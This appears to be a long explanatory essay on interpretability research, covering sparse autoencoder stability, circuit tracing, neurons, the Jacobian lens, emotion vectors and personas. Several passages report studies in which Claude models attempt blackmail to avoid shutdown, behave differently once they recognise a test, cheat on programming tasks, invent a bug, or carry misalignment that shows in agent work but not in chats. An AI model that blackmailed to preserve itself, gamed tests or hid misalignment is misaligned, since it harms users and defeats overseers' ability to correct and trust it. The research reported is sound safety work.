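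Only 42% of features were shared between SAEs with about 32,000 features on Pythia 160M, a small open model, and 30% between SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, around 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Bigger SAEs overlapped less, so scale doesn't seem to solve the problem of low overlap. An older design that penalises the sum of feature strengths gave more repeatable results than TopK.

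Some of the features that did not recur had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the most similar feature in another SAE responded to something unrelated. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is a stable unit. Researchers have found plausible labels even for features of SAEs trained on networks with random weights.

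Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later reported more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. On average, a feature from one SAE had a close match in about 75% of the others, and most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Their matching standard was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions, and their SAEs were smaller.

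The stable features also contributed more to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstructions and measured how much worse the predictions became. Removing unstable features worsened them much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely these are active. The unstable features tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

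Unstable features from different runs still occupied much the same region of activation space, so they may be different directions within a shared region. In such cases, the whole region is a better candidate for a unit than any single direction in it.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from many runs, kept the ones most likely to recur, and used them to build an SAE that reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. This is a practical remedy for dependence on the seed, but not for dependence on the SAE's size. A feature that recurs in every SAE of one size could still split into several features in an SAE of another size.

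### Two features for green

Even a stable feature may not have the effect its label suggests. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to name the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active features look almost identical. Both respond to text about green and directly favour green-related tokens as output. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other has no effect.

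The ineffective feature feeds into features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. When the question was "What is the hex value of green?", inhibiting that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. So each feature causes some answers but not others, much as HDL was relevant to a second disease that total cholesterol couldn't predict.

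The Anthropic researchers then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that did. A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing would score 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature most, 0.381 when it also saw which later features each one fed into, and 0.355 when it saw the favoured output tokens as well. The groups were small and deliberately difficult, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. Researchers label most features from the passages that activate them, but in this test Opus was barely better than guessing when it used only those passages to predict an intervention's effect.

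The distinction can matter for safety. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to concern desperation, and researchers strengthened each one in a test scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Only one made the model attempt blackmail. That feature fed into features about acting out of desperation, while the others fed into features about discussing desperation.

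### Tracing a circuit from Dallas to Austin

Circuit tracing tries to map these connections systematically. An SAE rewrites activations at one point in a model but doesn't show how one feature produces another. A transcoder instead predicts a feed-forward step's output from its input, using a larger number of features, few of which are active at once. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

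Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of several later layers. Replacing all the feed-forward steps with this transcoder gives a replacement model. To analyse a prompt, researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model. One feature's influence on another can then be calculated by multiplication. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3, and each unit of it adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, the link between them has strength 1.5. An attribution graph shows these links, from the words of the prompt to the scores of possible next tokens.

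The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the software package *circuit-tracer* includes error nodes in the graph and computes their effects alongside those of features and input tokens. Each error node represents the difference between what the original feed-forward step produced and what the transcoder predicted. Including these nodes makes the graph add up to the original model's output on that prompt. But an error node is a list of numbers that nobody has explained, and the graph doesn't show where the error came from.

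Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin". In simplified form, the graph looks like this:

```
Dallas ─────▶ Texas ───────────┐
   │                           ▼
   └─────────────────────▶ say "Austin"
                               ▲
capital ────▶ say a capital ───┘
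```

To test it, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". These are interchange interventions on a variable whose value is a place, and they are persuasive because they work with such different values. However, the graph also has a direct link from Dallas to "say Austin", so the Texas features don't completely screen off the city's name from the answer.

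Interventions like these are essential because a graph describes the replacement model, which can differ from the original. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research, the largest replacement model has the same top-ranked token as the original on 50% of prompts. Error nodes correct the mismatch one prompt at a time by adding whatever the transcoder missed. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, only what happened to that information along the way.

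Each graph also covers only one prompt, so someone would have to trace many related prompts to learn whether a circuit is stable. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire have worked together on replications and extensions, which Neuronpedia hosts. Replicating the method on new models doesn't establish that it would find the same circuit twice. Transcoders learn features in much the same way as SAEs, so their features may also depend on the random seed.

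### The return to neurons

A circuit made of the model's own neurons would need no replacement model and no error nodes. The non-profit laboratory Transluce was early to reconsider this possibility. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper with Transluce co-authors, that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. They trace circuits by calculating how sensitive the model's output is to each neuron, and find circuits that causally affect that output.

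In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further and argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence as a co-author of the 2020 paper that made the cat and car neuron famous. Cammarata now argues that the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report in the Chinese technology press, adds that fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate it, while round objects lower its activation. The earlier researchers had used a program to generate images that activated the neuron most. Cats and dogs were so common in the training data that whiskers and fur appeared in these images, so the neuron seemed to detect animals.

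The 2020 paper also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as though the network were storing it there for later use. Storage would require a later neuron to read the combination, and Cammarata now says that none does.

In a more direct test, described by Leiphone, Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If having too few neurons leads to superposition, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead they stayed readable but became less specific. One neuron, for instance, detected curves at all the angles that had previously been divided among ten neurons. This is good evidence about that layer, but curves at different angles are easy to merge into a broader category. It is less clear how a language model with too few neurons would handle thousands of unrelated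 facts.

### Poles and recursive generalisation

Cammarata's best-known estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. In many recent models, each neuron's output is the product of two numbers, so it can be positive or negative. The model scales the neuron's vector by the size of this output, then adds it to the residual stream if the output is positive and subtracts it if the output is negative. The two signs are the neuron's two poles, and each can respond to different things. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, that about 7% have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. Because the estimate counts poles separately, a neuron with a different job at each pole can count as two poles with one main job each.

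Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases result from recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that responds to one kind of input begins responding to similar inputs, and then to inputs similar to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron was polysemantic.

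This is much less worrying than superposition, because the things that share a neuron are related. But a sensible explanation of how the neuron came to respond to them doesn't make its responses a single variable. If "iy" and "do it yourself" should be followed by different words, the later layers must use other neurons to tell them apart, and the first neuron's value alone doesn't determine what the model will do.

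Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), contains more systematic tests, run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss (its average error at predicting the next token) by only 2.9%.

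Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons had caused them and which later neurons responded. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

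They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's value at each token. In text where the neuron was highly active, putting these guesses in place of a disabled neuron undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
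- A model used the description to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, since a random passage is unlikely to mention Colorado. The second is closer to the test of screening off, because it measures how well the description can replace the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examine neurons by what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the token "John" in texts about the Gospel of John and also in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron would look very polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

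*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compared neurons with other tools on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. These results are respectable for units that require no training, but they don't show that neurons are better units than features.

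Both sides of the dispute about superposition may be partly right. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. The dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B make this plausible. The model has 458,752 neurons, each with its own output vector, but its residual stream can hold only 4,096 vectors at right angles to one another. Most of the output vectors must therefore overlap with others, even if the neurons themselves don't use superposition.

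### Objections to the case for neurons

Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on the chosen thresholds. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has a single function depends on how many of these weak responses count and how broad a single function can be. Among neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of strong responses were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were relatively small. Cammarata regards any such score as a rough guide.

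Another weakness of the 92.2% figure is that it comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This number rose with model size in all four families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models. An explanation that needs 286,000 parts for one token is not very economical, even if each part is clearly labelled.

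The Goodfire figure also leaves out an expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Choosing the strongest neurons across the whole model instead reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which determines the tokens each expert receives. A neuron that receives only one kind of token will look specialised even if it would respond to many other kinds.

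In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) questions whether the results would hold for unusual text. A description based on ordinary documents could predict a neuron's behaviour in other ordinary documents but fail on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), nonsense, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The test of stability matters most for such text, because people mainly want interpretability to warn them about behaviour they haven't seen before.

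Other researchers doubt that readable neurons would greatly improve our understanding of models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports several reactions. Christopher Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

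Combinations of neurons clearly matter in some cases. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent related concepts. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that a model uses to add months. Several track a simple property of the sum, such as whether it is odd or even, but none specifies the sum itself, so an experimenter has to change several together to turn 14 into 15 inside the model. The sum is therefore a better candidate than any single neuron for a causal unit that explains which month the model names.

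## Workspaces, emotion concepts and personas as candidate units

The fact that a model adds 6 and 8 explains why it names February, but doesn't help predict whether it will admit a mistake or threaten someone. To make such predictions about each other, people use higher-level descriptions, such as what a person has in mind, how they feel, or what their character is. In 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed workspaces, emotion concepts and personas as the counterparts of these in language models.

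### The Jacobian lens

The idea of a workspace comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run side by side in the brain, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude. The theory is meant to explain consciousness, but they take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

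People can usually put the contents of their workspace into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore searched for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool is the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and the output is the residual stream after the last layer, at position *t*′. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of many such tables:

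*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*).

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, and every pair of positions in which *t*′ is the same as *t* or later. Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ estimates what it will contribute to the final residual stream. The model's own last multiplication, *W*_U, then converts this into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*J*_ℓ *h*)).

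Here "norm" is a rescaling step and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words for any layer and position. Each row of *W*_U *J*_ℓ corresponds to one token and is a direction in activation space called that token's lens vector.

The averaging matters because a single prompt doesn't separate what an activation stands for from how the model uses it in that prompt. Suppose an activation stands for France, and four prompts ask for the country's capital, language, currency and continent. In each prompt, strengthening the activation raises the score of the correct answer by 2 and the score of "France" by 1. If we looked at only one prompt, the activation would seem to stand for that prompt's answer, such as "Paris" or "euro". Over all four prompts, the average increase is 0.5 for each answer and 1 for "France", so "France" ranks highest.

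An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J*_ℓ and applies *W*_U directly. This method assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer, which is roughly true for the last layers but not for earlier ones.

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so some combination of lens vectors can produce practically any activation. To pick out a smaller region, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that have the form

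*a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₖ*v*ₖ,

where the *v*s are any *k* lens vectors and none of the *a*s is negative. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point of this form.

The choice of *k* can greatly change the J-space. With three lens vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the J-space is three half-lines if *k* is 1 and the entire plane if *k* is 2. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice somewhat arbitrary, but they usually keep *k* to 25 or less because about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once. Beyond that number, another lens vector improves the reconstruction of an activation no more than a random direction does. With *k* set this way, the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in activations.

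### Replacing a spider with an ant

The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor the answer, 8, but it ranks high in the J-lens readout in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activations' components along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

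They repeated this with 50 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

One possible explanation is that the vector for "spider" already contains a little of "8". Neel Nanda considers a related explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities, so a model could reach "Paris" without first identifying the country. If either explanation were right, swapping the answers directly should work at the same layers as swapping the intermediate concepts, but Gurnee and colleagues found that the intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier. When Opus 4.5 calculated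 (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 also reached the top of the readout in that order.

Nanda finds this evidence convincing, and he and two junior researchers replicated the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But in some of their prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the alternative explanations may be right in some cases.

Gurnee and colleagues also found vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the J-lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component, which typically held 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. This is how often the model's answer followed each kind of swap, over 90 prompts:

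| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the separately derived vector | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The same change succeeds about equally often whether it is made with the lens vectors or the J-space components. This is good evidence that the intervention is unambiguous, although the two methods may not succeed on the same prompts. The remainder seems to work mainly by altering the J-space in later layers, because it has little effect when the J-space can't change.

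The same swap should also work for different questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Sonnet 4.5's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if the model had stored a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

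Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of number words worst. Most failures occurred when the original word's lens vector was only weakly active before the swap. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them don't line up with the tokens for number words. So "which country is this about?" is a good candidate for a causal unit, but a J-lens reading of a number may not be.

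### What a model can do without its J-space

Sonnet 4.5 can also use information that the J-space swap doesn't change. Gurnee and colleagues gave it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

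A test with line lengths gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage with lines of regular width, it broke lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in its J-lens readout. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long the lines were. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties then changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the answer, the same replacement changed it from F to S. The replacement had no effect on where the model broke lines.

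The J-space's contents therefore come much closer to screening off the other activations when the model has to name or reason about the language than when it only continues the text.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was likely to say next, so as not to block the answer. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, find answers in a passage and take multiple-choice tests about as well as before. With the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

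Gurnee and colleagues describe the abilities that survive as automatic and those that suffer as flexible. This distinction fits many of the results, but they can't predict in advance which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that not needing it could define "automatic" for a language model. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, so testing it requires an independent way to classify tasks.

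### Training a model on what it would say

If a model reasons with representations of words it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

1. They started Haiku 4.5 on 10,000 tasks and cut off each transcript at a random turn.
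2. They added a question that asked the model to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had Haiku write an answer based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave.
4. They deleted the principles from the prompt and trained Haiku to give the same answers without them.

The training covered only the answers, not the behaviour in the tasks, and the later evaluations included no requests to reflect. In one evaluation, Haiku had to report on work in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, Haiku's instructions included a hidden order to deceive users, and the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

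Words such as "ethical" and "truth" also became more common in the J-lens readout. When the researchers removed the lens vectors for 176 words of this kind, the trained model's score for invented bugs rose back to 0.22, while the original Haiku's stayed at 0.25. In the deception test, removing 63 such vectors raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's by 0.10, so much of the increase may be unrelated to the training.

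Nanda doesn't consider this strong evidence for the workspace account, because several other theories of how language models work could have led someone to try the same training. He also has doubts about removing lens vectors while a model writes long answers. In one such experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it wrote this in 3% of runs and tried blackmail in 13 of 180.

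This could mean that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But removing those vectors also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding words, and not having written "this is a test" may itself change what the model writes next. Lens vectors are defined by their effect on what a model says, so it is hard to change the internal variable without also changing the text directly. The spider swap is less open to this objection because the model never had to write "spider" or "ant".

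### Comparisons with the brain

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, commented at the request of Gurnee and colleagues. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they find many parallels between the theory's workspace and the J-space. The J-space holds what a model can report, has limited room, and many parts of the model read from it. For example, in the middle layers, the next feed-forward step amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplifies the output directions of single neurons hardly more than random ones.

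They also describe several differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace all at once, which they call ignition. Their first draft noted that nobody had shown this in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences in which one word was a mathematical blend of two country names. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From 38% of the way through the layers, the activations were nearly always close to one country or the other.

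The J-space may be closer in capacity to human working memory, which can hold only three or four things, than it first seemed. It appeared to hold 25, but many of those 25 lens vectors are near-synonyms or aspects of one topic. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two at any single layer.

The brain's workspace also depends on signals that loop back through the same cells, while a transformer passes information only forward through its layers as it processes each token. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to have specialised cells with long connections between distant regions. The J-space consists of directions in the same activations that carry the model's other information and has no neurons of its own, so its boundaries depend on the lens that researchers use to find it.

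### When the lens changes

Gurnee and colleagues list several ways in which the J-lens is approximate. It replaces the later layers, which are nonlinear, with one linear map. It treats the workspace as a loose collection of words, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. It can also identify only concepts that have a single token. In the blackmail scenario, for instance, the readout contained "black" because "blackmail" is more than one token.

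The researchers built a second tool, the template lens, for longer words. It computes a vector for each word by averaging the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally complete. They asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. When they replaced Tchaikovsky's vector with Beethoven's, the answer changed from Russian to German. Swapping the lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names did not produce this change.

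*R-Lens* (2026) later modified the J-lens. It keeps the averaging but treats some of the non-linear steps as constant when calculating sensitivities, which reduces the errors that build up over many layers. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. At the word "Verona", "Italy" was the top word around layer 5 with the R-lens but ranked below 1,000th with the J-lens. The improvement was largest in the biggest models and absent in the smallest.

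These results cast doubt on where the workspace begins. Gurnee and colleagues place it between 38% and 92% of the way through the layers, partly because J-lens readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, but they acknowledge that this could be a flaw in the lens. In Qwen3.6-27B, J-lens vectors form four or five distinct bands of layers, while R-lens vectors form only two or three. The experiment with blended country names is better evidence for a boundary at 38%, at least in Sonnet 4.5, because its main measurement didn't use a lens.

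Anthropic's October 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes a further version, the J++ lens, by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. The lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. These weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The lens also adopts the R-lens's changes and filters out spurious tokens. It finds the expected intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

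"The animal is a spider" can be a real variable in the model even if different lenses give different results, just as a cup of tea has a temperature even if two thermometers disagree about it. The case for a real variable is stronger because vectors that researchers found without any lens have much the same effect. The exact direction for "spider", the layers where it first appears, and the border of the J-space are less stable parts of the account. Nanda regards the J-lens as one approximate way to access a model's working memory, not the canonical one.

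Choosing a lens for its sensible readouts is somewhat risky, because some sparse autoencoder features also had clear labels but didn't recur when researchers changed the random seed. Interventions are a better guide. *R-Lens* reports that removing the vector for the intermediate concept in 30 questions reduced accuracy much more with R-lens vectors than with J-lens vectors in nearly every model. This suggests that the R-lens finds directions closer to the ones the models use.

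The workspace may also be absent or hard to find in small models. *J-Lens* (2026) reports a failed replication on GPT-2, in which the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest version. One of the tests measured how highly each lens ranked the correct answer, which isn't the J-lens's purpose. Even in Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens predicts the next token less well than the logit lens through most of the layers. But the J-lens also did worse on a test meant to favour it.

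The J-lens does well on economy. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, each *J*_ℓ has as many entries as the rotation that Wu and colleagues trained to find a single variable in Alpaca. But one *J*_ℓ gives a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and it is not fitted to the tasks later used to test it. A J-lens made from as few as ten prompts beats the logit lens.

### Emotion concepts

Another study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, April 2026), started from 171 words for emotions. The researchers had the model write stories about characters experiencing each emotion, then ran the stories back through it and averaged the activations to get one vector per emotion. To strengthen an emotion, they added a multiple of its vector to the residual stream.

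When the researchers added the vector for a pleasant emotion while the model read about an activity, the model became more likely to choose that activity. They also used the blackmail scenario with an early version of Sonnet 4.5 that resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening the desperation vector made blackmail more common, and strengthening the calm vector made it less common. Strengthening desperation also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Sometimes the model cheated without any emotional language in its reasoning, which makes it less likely that the vector worked only by putting desperate words into the text.

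These vectors are simple, since each is an average, and they affect several kinds of behaviour. The effects of changing one are less clear. As Gurnee and colleagues note, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the AI assistant. Adding desperation could therefore lead the model to treat any of them as desperate, and the consequences would depend on which one. For example, a frightened user might need reassurance, while a frightened assistant might act rashly.

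Only one of the desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5 led to blackmail, which adds to this concern. If an averaged vector mixes that kind of feature with the others, its effect will depend on the mixture, as with total cholesterol. A more promising unit might combine an emotion with the character who has it and whether that character is acting on it.

The experiments show that desperation makes blackmail more likely, but they don't show that an emotion vector screens off other details. Someone who knew only the strength of the desperation vector would still struggle to predict what the model would do in a particular conversation.

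### Personas

The largest candidate unit is an entire character. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out Anthropic's persona selection model in February 2026. According to this theory, a language model learns during pretraining to predict text by and about many different people and fictional characters, and post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The theory implies that a good way to predict what an AI assistant will do is to ask what that character would do.

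The theory also predicts how training on one behaviour might affect others. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to an honest programmer who cheats on 1% of tests, and 5% to an unscrupulous one who cheats on 80%. Training then rewards cheating once. If training worked like Bayes' rule, the probability of the unscrupulous programmer would rise to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0095), or about 81%, and the model would probably become less honest in other ways too. But if the prompt had asked for cheating, and both programmers were equally likely to comply, the probabilities wouldn't change.

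Something like this does happen, although training isn't literally Bayesian. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, and it became misaligned in ways that nobody had trained. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the misalignment. The effect of that instruction would be hard to explain if cheating were an isolated habit.

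An intervention on a persona is harder to define. Researchers can change a model's character with an instruction, a long conversation, further training or a steering vector. For example, Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, and steering models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt other identities. Personas pass the test of unambiguous intervention only if all these methods have the same effect whenever they produce the same character.

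Some results from the J-lens suggest that a model playing a villain on request may be in quite a different state from one that training has made villainous, even if both write the same words. Gurnee and colleagues instructed Sonnet 4.5 to play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. Just before its replies, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in the readout. They didn't when the model was playing its usual role, or in the version from before post-training. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, the readout for an ordinary programming request included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Nobody has yet compared the same character produced by instruction and by training.

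Personas can also vary with the task. After safety training, MacDiarmid and colleagues' model behaved well in chats but remained misaligned when it worked as a programming agent. It might have had two personas, or one deceptive persona that hid its misalignment in chats. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these, but the J-lens showed the words about deception on programming prompts and not on others, which fits two personas better. Researchers need this kind of independent evidence because a persona inferred only from behaviour doesn't explain that behaviour.

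The Assistant may also be more than just another character the model can play. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a message from a user who had taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and was pleased that the pain had gone. After post-training, "unsafe" and "WARNING" ranked high in the readout while the model was still reading the message. Before post-training, the readout at the same point contained words such as "pain" and "feels". Post-training apparently changed how the model reads other people's words as well as which character it plays.

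Even a correct account of the Assistant's character can lead to a wrong prediction. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its reply themselves, using the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout, as if the model was about to object, but in 88% of cases it went on to argue for that option. Someone who knew only the Assistant's preferences would have expected it to disagree. To predict what it wrote, they would also have needed to know how the reply began.

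## The objection that too many descriptions fit

Suppose a cup of tea cools for four minutes, and call its exact states at the start of each minute *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and *t*₄. Over the same four minutes, a simple traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. If we let *t*₁ and *t*₄ stand for red, *t*₂ for green and *t*₃ for amber, then the tea runs through the traffic light's program. The same method works for any program and any object whose state keeps changing.

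Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 used arguments of this kind against the idea that a system carries out a computation whenever someone can map its states onto the computation's states. If every object carries out every computation, it is not a discovery that a brain or a language model carries out a particular one. Geiger and colleagues discuss these "triviality arguments" in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

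An obvious reply is that the mapping between the tea and the traffic light covers only what actually happened. If a pedestrian had pressed the button, the light would have changed sooner, but nothing in the tea corresponds to the button. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore required that the parts of a system implementing a computation correspond to the computation's parts and have matching causal relations. Interchange interventions test for much the same thing. Philosophers generally assumed that stricter requirements like these would block triviality arguments, but two papers from 2025 suggest that they don't always.

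### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues ask whether the usual tests of an explanation rule out all but one candidate. Statisticians call this property identifiability. For example, if we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't identify either of them, however accurately we measure the sum.

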